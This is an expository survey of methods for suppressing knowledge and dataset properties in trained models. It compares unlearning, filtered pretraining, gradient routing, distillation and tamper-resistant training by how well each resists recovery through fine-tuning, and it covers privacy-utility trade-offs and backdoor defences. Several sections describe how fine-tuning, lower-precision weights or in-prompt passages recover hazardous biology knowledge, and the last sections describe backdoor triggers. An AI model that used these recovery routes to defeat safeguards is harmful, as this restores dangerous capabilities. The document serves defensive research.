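Of the published methods, JensUn best resists the recovery of suppressed knowledge. It trains a model to answer "No idea" using a bounded loss. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics covered in Llama-3.2-3B's original training data. They count a fact as remembered if the model correctly answers any of many rewordings of the question, a stricter standard than most. The original model scored 76%. The table shows models after 400 steps of unlearning.

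| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence to a refusal | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Models trained with RMU recovered far less suppressed knowledge here than in Doshi and Stickland's tests. The open-ended questions or the narrow forget set could explain the difference.

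Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three, much as Deeb and Roger do. It answered 5% of the held-out questions after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, or about 3 and 9 questions out of 60. So some knowledge had survived, but much less than one would expect from the 88% recovery rates. Storing the weights at lower precision has exposed forgotten knowledge in other unlearned models, but it recovered none in this one.

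These figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. Deeb and Roger broke a defence designed to obstruct fine-tuning, but they had to search training settings more extensively than they did for ordinary unlearning. Singh and colleagues' largest model has eight billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuning tests of other losses used models of similar size or smaller, so it is unknown how well these results carry over to much larger models.

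Fine-tuning brought back much less of the forgotten knowledge when JensUn had run for longer, a difference that the usual test before fine-tuning would not have shown. The model scored 0% on the forgotten questions after 200 steps of unlearning and 1% after 400 steps. Fine-tuning on the retain set then raised the 200-step model to 23% and the 400-step model to only 3%.

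## What makes a suppression hold?

Knowledge that remains in the weights tends to come back, so suppression has held best when the final network never stored it. The model's owner can remove the unwanted information from the training data, copy the model's permitted behaviour into a new network, or confine the knowledge to a few neurons during training and then delete those neurons. The owner can also keep the finished network and train it against simulated fine-tuning, but this method has done poorly in later tests.

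### Altering the data to hide a ratio

Alongside property unlearning, Stock and colleagues tried simple changes to the training data. They added random noise to images or mirrored them. On census records they used *k-anonymisation*, which coarsens values such as age and marital status until each record looks the same as several others. They also tried giving everyone the same value for sex, and training on artificial records from a generative network fitted to the real ones.

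The attacker had to find out whether the digit images had been darkened, whether the face dataset included Black people, or what the ratio of men to women was in the census data. The results are averages over 40 target models.

| Data | Change to the data | Attack accuracy | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 100% → 51% | −1.3 points |
| MNIST digits | random black and white pixels | 100% → 62% | −1.0 |
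| UTKFace | Gaussian noise | 86.5% → 52% | −13 |
| UTKFace | random black and white pixels | 86.5% → 53% | −4.4 |
| UTKFace | mirroring | 86.5% → 76.5% | +3.1 |
| Census | k-anonymisation | 91.5% → 63% | −1.4 to −3.5 |
| Census | same value for sex | 91.5% → 63.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 |
| Census | artificial records | 91.5% → 61.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 |

On the digits, Gaussian noise reduced the attack to guessing and lowered the model's accuracy only slightly. On the faces, it lowered accuracy by 13 points from the original 61%.

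Adding noise to photographs doesn't change who is in them, so a collection without Black people still has none. The attack may have failed because its shadow models were trained on clean images, so the weights of a model trained on noisy images were unlike theirs. Stock and colleagues caution that they did not test an attacker who applies the same changes to the shadow models' data. They expect such an attacker to do better, while the owner would lose just as much accuracy.

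They consider synthetic records the most promising option for tabular data, but the generator imitates the original data, so it probably reproduces the ratio of men to women. They suggest adapting the generator to produce a different ratio. That would change the property itself, as subsampling does, without discarding anyone's record.

### Releasing text with a random ratio

*QuanText* does change the ratio. It is a method for owners who want to share a text dataset without revealing, say, what proportion of the patients in it are women:

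1. Use a public dataset of a similar kind to construct a list of γ candidate distributions for each attribute.
2. Find the *k* candidates closest to the private data and pick one of them at random.
3. Give each text new attributes so that the whole collection follows the chosen distribution, with as few changes as possible.
4. Have a language model rewrite each text to match, reusing relevant phrases from the original.

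Suppose the candidates are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% women, *k* is 2, and the true share is 70%. The released texts will have either 60% or 80% women. An attacker who knows the candidates and sees 80% can conclude only that the true share was above 60%.

The method has a formal guarantee. If α is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret beforehand, the chance after seeing the released data is at most

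α · (γ/*k*)^(1 + s),

where *s* is zero for a single attribute and grows when attributes depend on one another. With one attribute and γ/*k* = 2, the release can at most double the attacker's chance. The proof assumes that the language model always follows its instructions and that writing style reveals nothing about content.

The guarantee weakens quickly with more attributes. In a test on political tweets, stance and sentiment both depended on which of five topics a tweet was about, which makes *s* equal to 10. With γ/*k* = 2, the multiplier is 2¹¹, or 2,048. The secret was a percentage with two decimal places, so if the attacker considered all of its roughly 10,000 possible values equally likely, the bound would be about 20%. With γ/*k* = 3, the multiplier is 177,147, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative.

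Lowering γ/*k* from 12 to 2 raised the average error of an attack on the tweets from about one percentage point to ten and reduced a utility score from 0.85 to 0.77. This score averages four measures of how closely the new texts resemble the old ones, and it might miss some damage. For example, if the rewriting changes a patient's diagnosis, the doctor's advice may no longer be sound.

The attack only labelled the released texts and counted them. It did not use the candidate list, and the experiments did not include a model trained on the released texts. Under the proof's assumptions, the guarantee would also cover such a model, because training on those texts can't add information about the originals.

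### Pretraining on filtered text

To keep a language model from learning a subject, a developer can leave the documents that teach it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter began with a keyword search, which let about 92% of the documents through. The strictest version discarded the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. To replace the missing text, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once.

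O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

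O'Brien and colleagues took more careful measurements than much of the work on unlearning. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the usual WMDP biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They found no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

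Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking did not, but fine-tuning combined with such a passage defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

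Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then trained the filtered models on the rewritten papers. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they still learned from the text how biology questions tend to be answered.

Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which is within reach of a determined attacker. Finding the text to train on may be harder. WMDP reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be more difficult to assemble.

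### Copying the outputs into a new network

Filtering requires a label for every document, and applying it to a finished model means retraining from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead use knowledge distillation, training a student network to copy an unlearned model's outputs on ordinary unlabelled text.

Imitation alone is not enough to make a suppression hold. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English model almost perfectly, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English model learned it. A student that started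 from random weights and imitated the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

The difference comes from where each model started. The bilingual model could match the outputs by changing just enough to hide its Korean ability. The new student started with no Korean and learned almost none from the outputs it copied. This is direct evidence that a loss on outputs can reach its minimum while the weights keep what the loss was meant to remove.

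The result largely carried over when the teacher was an unlearned model, though how well it worked depended on the teacher. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Unlearning with RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Unlearning with a loss that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every token left 80% and 1.3%, and that teacher's student was harder to retrain.

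Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβ · N,

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The student then imitates the undamaged model until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained material. A larger α removes more of the old knowledge but makes the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the result was as hard to retrain as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

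These results come from the 100-million-parameter models and up to 500 steps of retraining. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the test, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that a longer repair would recover the lost performance.

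### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

A developer who is training a new model anyway can decide where it stores a subject. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reserve some neurons for unwanted knowledge and delete them after training. During training, each activation *a* passes through

*a*′ = *m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the gradient. The output is therefore always *a*. Like the gradient reversal layer, this changes only the backward pass. On hazardous text, *m* is 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the others in the same layer, so the reserved neurons do most of the learning.

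Confining hazardous knowledge to reserved neurons can work even when many hazardous documents have no label, through an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved neurons can predict the words in labelled virology papers, they also help predict unlabelled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those papers, which weakens the training signal that would teach the other neurons the subject. A filter can't do this, since any document it misses trains the whole network.

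Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 of them. When all of them were labelled, filtering was more robust, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after the researchers corrected for gradient routing's general loss of performance. That loss grew with the amount of text they routed.

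Their test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters is less convincing. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology and 1.94 on general text. After a short repair and 20 steps of training on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general text. The deletion had therefore affected virology more, but training on two documents is a very weak attack.

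Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the separation. Hazardous text updates only the reserved weights. Those weights are set to zero for text that is certainly harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain text trains the network normally. The researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. The share that leaked into the remaining weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

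They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had never lost the subject:

| Method | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
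| Improved gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovery after gradient routing took two-thirds as much biology as the model would have seen in ordinary training, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. Gradient routing also needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general knowledge. The model's slightly weaker general performance may explain some of its robustness to retraining. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early to match its general performance, and in the later stages it was no harder to retrain than the model with the biology-only filter.

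In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer has a large core and a small module for each subject, and its output is

*h*_out = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · Eᵢ(*h*_in),

where Eᵢ is a module and *m*ᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if not. The developer can leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else. One training run then does the work of several filtered models, five in their main comparison.

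The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter version, text on a restricted subject also updated the core half the time, because this helps the model learn the subject. Even so, models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters closely matched models trained on filtered data. A small model trained on children's stories performed as well on the core material as an ordinary model does after 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtering.

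The fine-tuning test was mild. It used about 0.5 million tokens, little more than 1% of the roughly 40 million tokens of text the 800-million-parameter model had on each restricted subject. The modular models resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models and much better than unlearned ones. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with a larger fine-tuning budget, even from filtered models.

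Two papers from October 2026 apply the idea to other kinds of model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses it in reinforcement learning on models with 8 billion parameters and in supervised fine-tuning on models with 32 billion. The method trains removable additions to a frozen model, so deleting them can undo only what the model learned during that later training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable *experts*, the sub-networks that some language models switch on and off for different tokens.

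### Simulating the attack during training

A developer may want to protect an existing model without replacing its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attacker's fine-tuning inside the loss. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as circuit breaking, and minimises

λ_TR · 𝔼_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

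Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, and L_TR is high if that round restored the hazardous knowledge. The retain term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to the originals.

Computing exactly how each original weight affects the result of many training steps would take a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. If the attack moves a weight from 2.0 to 1.4, TAR calculates which way the weight should move from 1.4 and applies that change at 2.0. It repeats this for several attacks before each update, which makes training slow.

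Whether suppression holds depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high prediction loss on hazardous text, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. However, the paper's main comparison averages the results over the attacks. An attacker can try several settings and keep the one that works, so TAR's worst result is more informative than its average.

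According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because training it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports weaknesses in both TAR and a similar safeguard called SEAM. TAR trains a model to resist the attacks that its developers simulate, much as property unlearning trains a model to defeat a particular meta-classifier.

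### Which of these results can be compared?

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor basis for comparison. A step in the Wikipedia experiment contained about 260,000 tokens of biology, roughly eight times as many as a step in *Deep Ignorance*. The Wikipedia model had fully recovered after 350 steps, whereas the filtered models were still resistant when O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack after 10,000. The Wikipedia experiment also measured how well a model predicted encyclopedia articles, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer difficult questions.

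A model that never saw the unwanted text, the control in the relearning tests, is a better baseline, and most of these experiments include one.

| Method | Largest model compared with a filtered one | Fine-tuning test | Resistance compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDO | 100 million parameters | 500 steps | equal at the strongest settings |
| Improved gradient routing | 254 million | 92 million tokens | equal to the strict filter |
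| Removable modules | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens | about equal |

By this measure the three methods look equally good, but the strongest attacks were on the smallest models. No one has yet shown that distillation or gradient routing can match filtering in a model with billions of parameters under an attack as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering has the best evidence, although the 6.9-billion-parameter models in that paper are still small by 2026 standards.

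None of these fine-tuning tests involved a dataset property. Filtering and gradient routing need labels that separate unwanted documents from harmless ones, and documents can't be labeled that way when the property is a ratio. The closest equivalent to filtering is to train on data with a different ratio.

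## How much task performance must suppression cost?

When accuracy falls after suppression, part of the drop may be unavoidable, because no model could do the task as well without the hidden information. Part may come from the method, which can remove more information than necessary. The drop can also be measured incorrectly, for example if the model used for comparison was badly trained.

### When groups have different base rates

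Suppose a network predicts who earns over $50,000, and its owner hides everyone's sex completely. The representation then has the same distribution for men and women, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this forces some errors whenever the groups' *base rates* differ. A base rate is the share of a group that really has the positive label, here a high income. With base rates of 30% for men and 10% for women, the proof takes four steps:

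1. The classifier sees only the representation, so it labels the same share *q* of men and of women as high earners.
2. In any group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share labelled as high earners and the true share. If 30 of 100 men are high earners and the classifier picks out only 20 men, it must be wrong about at least 10.
3. The men's error rate is therefore at least |0.3 − *q*|, and the women's is at least |*q* − 0.1|.
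4. Whatever *q* is, these two distances sum to at least 0.2, the distance between 0.1 and 0.3.

For any base rates *p*₀ and *p*₁,

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁|,

so at least one group has an error rate of half the difference or more, here 10%. More data or a larger model can't lower this minimum. The choice of *q* only decides who bears the errors. At *q* = 0.2, each group could have an error rate of 10%. At *q* = 0.3, the classifier could be right about every man and wrong about 20% of the women. If women were only a tenth of the population, its overall error rate would then be just 2%.

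If sex is only partly hidden, the minimum falls by the *total variation distance* between the two groups' representations. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the groups are equally large and the best possible probe identifies sex correctly 55% of the time, the distance is 0.10, so the errors must sum to at least 0.10 instead of 0.20. LEACE blocks only linear probes, so it may leave a distance large enough to reduce the minimum to zero.

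Zhao and Gordon also trained networks with an adversary to hide sex, using census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women were high earners. For a classifier's predictions, the minimum is the 19.7-point difference in base rates minus the remaining difference between the shares of men and women that the classifier labels as high earners.

| Suppression weight | Overall error | Men's error plus women's | Difference in shares labelled | Minimum for the sum |
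|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

The results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the losses. Even without an adversary, the two error rates summed to 27.5%, more than the 19.7% that complete hiding would require, so the bound didn't rule out hiding sex without additional errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 6.5 points to the sum and brought the predictions for men and women only 0.4 points closer together. Most of that increase probably came from the training procedure, in which the task has little influence at such a high weight.

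An owner who wants only equal error rates for the two groups faces no such minimum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier meets that condition even when base rates differ. But its predictions still reveal something about sex. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and the groups are the same size, guessing "man" for every high earner and "woman" for everyone else is right 60% of the time.

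### Must a useful representation reveal something else?

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) define a task's *fundamental leakage* as what its label alone reveals. They ask whether a useful representation can avoid revealing anything more about any attribute. Earlier papers had proposed this goal and named it after the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the access its job requires.

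Let *Y* be the task label, *Z* the representation and *S* any attribute of the input. Stadler and colleagues define

utility = log₂( accuracy on *Y* from *Z* / accuracy of always guessing the most common *Y* ),

attacker's gain on *S* = log₂( accuracy on *S* from *Z* and *Y* / accuracy on *S* from *Y* alone ).

A representation satisfies the principle at level γ if the gain is at most γ for every possible *S*. The theorem is that no representation with a utility above γ satisfies the principle at that level, provided that every label has some chance of occurring with every input. For example, a smile detector that is 90% accurate on evenly balanced photographs has a utility of log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. An attacker can therefore guess some attribute at least 1.8 times as accurately with the representation as without it.

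The proof relies on the fact that a representation can't reveal more about the label than it does about the input as a whole. Stadler and colleagues then use an attribute designed to capture everything the representation reveals about the input. Suppose there are four kinds of photograph, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Randomly dividing the most common kind into four equal parts and the next into two gives an attribute with eight equally likely values. An attacker without the representation has a one in eight chance of guessing the value correctly. A representation that shows only whether a photograph is of the most common kind doubles that chance to one in four.

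The condition about labels matters because if the input fully determined the label, the encoder could output only the label. Real labels such as "smiling" are partly a matter of opinion, so even the best prediction sometimes differs from the recorded label, and the difference gives the attacker extra information about the photograph.

This theorem doesn't rule out hiding sex, race and age without losing task performance when the task doesn't need them. The attribute in the proof is close to the identity of the input, combined with random numbers, and people may not care about keeping it secret. The gain is also a ratio, so it can be small in absolute terms. With a million equally likely values, a gain of 0.85 means guessing correctly 1.8 times in a million instead of once. The theorem also concerns attributes of single records, so it doesn't establish how much task performance is lost by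 hiding a dataset ratio.

The experiments are more relevant to ordinary attributes. Stadler and colleagues took 13,143 photographs of faces and used each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the secret. The attacker trained a classifier on the representations of a fifth of the photographs. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the utility. The attacker could infer whether a person was White from the representations of a network trained to detect smiles, and a person's sex from those of one trained to detect oval faces. When the researchers used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, its leakage fell, but the gain on some other attribute still exceeded the utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. In hospital records too, the gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the utility for every task.

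Comparing gains with utilities can make the leaks look larger than they are. If 80% of photographs share a label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of log₂ 1.25, or 0.32. An attacker who guesses an evenly balanced attribute with 63% accuracy has a higher gain than that. Still, the experiments show that a developer who hides one attribute has to test the others again.

Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least-privilege learning can't offer a better trade-off between privacy and utility than *local differential privacy*, which randomises each person's representation before anyone else sees it. Any two inputs must then produce a given output with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 2^ε. They prove that this guarantee implies their principle with γ = ε, so utility can't exceed ε under either. But the principle is a weaker requirement, and a method that meets it can come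 closer to the limit. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no label that the input almost determines, accuracy can reach about 59% with ε = 0.5 and about 71% with γ = 0.5.

### Comparing methods at the same level of suppression

To see how much of a loss is avoidable, one needs to know the best performance that any method could achieve with the same amount of leakage. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, give a general form of this problem. Let *X* be the data, *U* what the task needs and *S* what should stay hidden. Among all rules for turning *X* into a representation *Z*, including random ones, find the one that achieves

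maximum I(*U*; *Z*) subject to I(*S*; *Z*) ≤ *a* and I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *b*.

The limit *a* restricts leakage, and *b* restricts how much of the data the representation keeps in total. Solving the problem for every *a*, with *b* fixed, gives a *privacy-utility curve*. The drop along this curve as *a* falls to zero is the task performance that any method must lose to hide *S*. Running a real method with different suppression weights gives another curve, which can touch the ideal one but not rise above it. Any gap between the two curves is performance that a better method could recover.

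The ideal curve is rarely known for real data, but the curves of two methods can be compared. Suppose one method loses one point of accuracy and leaves a new probe at 60%, while another loses three points and leaves it at 52%. It isn't clear which is better until the first method is run at a higher weight. Comparing them at equal values of λ wouldn't help, because λ multiplies losses with different scales, as it does in Inf2Guard and Stock's penalty. Both methods also have to be tested with the same strong probe, because a weak one makes every point on a curve look more private than it is.

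### Is a dataset ratio cheaper to hide than an attribute?

A model seldom needs to know the share of women in its training data, so hiding that share ought to be cheap. An attribute tied to the label ought to be expensive, since hiding it also hides something about the answer. The theory supports this up to a point. Hartmann and colleagues' analysis implies that only a property that changes the correct answers must make predictions worse, and Zhao and Gordon's minimum grows with the difference in base rates. The published losses are harder to interpret:

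| Method | What it hides | Reported loss | What further tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property unlearning | dataset ratio or other property | 0.2 to 0.8 points | some other meta-classifiers still succeeded |
| Penalty on the inferred ratio | dataset ratio | under 0.2 points | others kept about half their R² |
| Inf2Guard, λ = 0.75 | ratio in a group of records | 2 to 9 points | new attacker 2 to 9 points above chance |
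| Adversarial training on tweets | attribute | 0 to 2.7 points | new classifier 6 to 13 points above chance |
| LEACE | attribute | 2 points | non-linear probes often succeeded |
| CUT and RMU | body of knowledge | 1.5 to 3.9 MMLU points for CUT | fine-tuning often reversed RMU |
| Filtered pretraining | body of knowledge | none found | resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |

As expected from the argument, the two smallest losses came from methods that hide a dataset property, but those methods also left much of the information behind. Inf2Guard was tested against a newly trained attacker and reduced task performance at least as much as LEACE did. The table therefore can't show that ratios can be hidden thoroughly with little loss of performance. Better evidence comes from the census models trained on different ratios of men to women, whose accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. Filtered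 pretraining suggests that whether the task needs the information matters more than whether it is a ratio, an attribute or a body of knowledge, since hazardous biology is a large subject but the general tests didn't depend on it.

Removing information a task doesn't need can still substantially reduce performance on that task if the network stores it together with information the task does need. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this on six language models with 254 million parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia articles. They used the improved form of gradient routing for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training but didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards. With more routing, the models' activations on biology articles became more distinct from those on other articles.

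They then made every model unlearn biology with three methods and compared the damage to other subjects once the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a variant of gradient difference, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower in the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped.

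The text, task and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so most of the ordinary model's loss under RMU and gradient difference was avoidable. It is less certain that the overlap between subjects caused the difference, because routing also concentrates biology in a small set of weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change the overlap alone. They also didn't fine-tune the models after unlearning, so models that appear to have forgotten biology equally may still retain different amounts of it.

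### Running the procedure on a model with nothing to remove

Fine-tuning and pruning can lower a model's accuracy even when there is nothing to suppress. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measures this effect in defences against backdoors. An attacker plants a *backdoor* by adding training images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and a wrong label. The trained classifier then gives that label whenever the trigger appears. Papers on defences usually attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary images to removing the backdoor.

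TARE, introduced in October 2026, applies the same defence to a twin of the model, trained with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison. The benchmark software won't run without poisoned images, so the twin usually gets ten out of 50,000, and the researchers check that the trigger doesn't work on it. Any accuracy the twin loses is the *tare*, the term for the container weight that a scale subtracts. The table shows averages over 11 runs for one common attack, in percentage points.

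| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD (distillation) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU (unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The last three defences reduce the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. Subtracting the twin's loss from the poisoned model's would therefore make removing the backdoor seem to improve accuracy. The poisoned models started about two points below their twins, and several defences bring a model to roughly the same final accuracy wherever it starts, so a model that starts lower loses less. Xu and colleagues report both losses but don't subtract them, because they can't tell how much of the difference comes from removing the backdoor.

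Suppression can even raise accuracy if the starting model was poorly trained. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, a configuration file keeps the learning rate from ever falling, which leaves the models under-trained. With one of these attacks, three defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Giving the faulty schedule to models that had been trained properly turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Fair Fine-tuning also trains an existing model further, so the benefit of extra training may conceal part of its cost.

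The loss in task performance also depends on how much data is available for the repair. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning reduced task performance by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Losses reported in papers that used different amounts of repair data therefore aren't comparable.

Language models vary much more. Xu and colleagues tested how fragile three poisoned models were by running 40 steps of a fine-tuning defence on each, a short training run they call a probe. Mistral-7B lost 33.7 points on MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.0 and Llama-3.2-3B lost 5.1. After 120 steps, the losses were 32.1, 5.8 and 13.4 points. The 40-step results showed which model fine-tuning would damage badly, but predicted the final losses of the other two poorly. Because all three models were poisoned, the results also can't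 show how much of the damage a clean model would have suffered.

The random selection of clean examples can affect the measured loss in task performance as much as the choice of model does. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues repeated a published defence on Qwen2.5-7B with three random selections of clean examples. Performance rose by 0.45 points with the first, fell by 8.60 with the second and rose by 0.70 with the third. A paper based on one run could have reported either no loss or a large one.

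In unlearning, a model retrained without the data to be forgotten serves as a control, because it shows how much performance falls from removing the data alone. Xu and colleagues found that retraining without 10% of TOFU's invented authors lowered model utility by 0.82 points (95% interval −1.17 to 2.81). Published results for unlearning algorithms on TOFU range from a 2-point gain to a 62-point loss. Forgetting the invented authors therefore need not lower utility much, and a large loss must come mostly from the algorithm or the measurement.

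For a dataset ratio, the equivalent twin is a model trained on data that already have the target ratio. Several of the property-penalty experiments included such models, because a target of 50% or 5% matched one of the true shares. Reporting their accuracy separately would show how much the procedure lowers accuracy when there is no ratio to change. Belrose and colleagues used a similar control for concept scrubbing when they removed random directions from LLaMA-7B.

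### What averages hide

Overall accuracy can hide a serious loss for a small group. In Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, the highest suppression weight raised the overall error rate by 4.4 percentage points. Their figures imply that the women's error rate rose from 8.0% to 12.4%. Only 11.3% of the women were high earners, so labelling every woman a low earner would have made fewer errors than the trained network.

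Averages over benchmarks have a similar problem. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) divides a model's score after unlearning by its score before, then averages this ratio over five benchmarks. Four test knowledge and reasoning, and the fifth measures perplexity on ordinary text. If the first four scores don't change, the average is at least 0.80 even when the model can no longer write a sentence. LLMU's effect on Zephyr came close to this. Like Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, the ratio also counts correct guesses as retained ability. On a four-option test, a fall from 60% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, counts as keeping 42% of the ability. *Where, What, and How to Forget* also reports each benchmark separately, which would reveal both problems.

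Averages also understate the damage to knowledge close to the forget set, as they did for virology and computer security after CUT. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the model's answers changed most on the retained examples whose representations were nearest to the forget set. Wybitul and colleagues likewise found more damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science than to subjects further from biology. Nothing in the loss protected those three subjects, because their unlearning methods had used no text on them.

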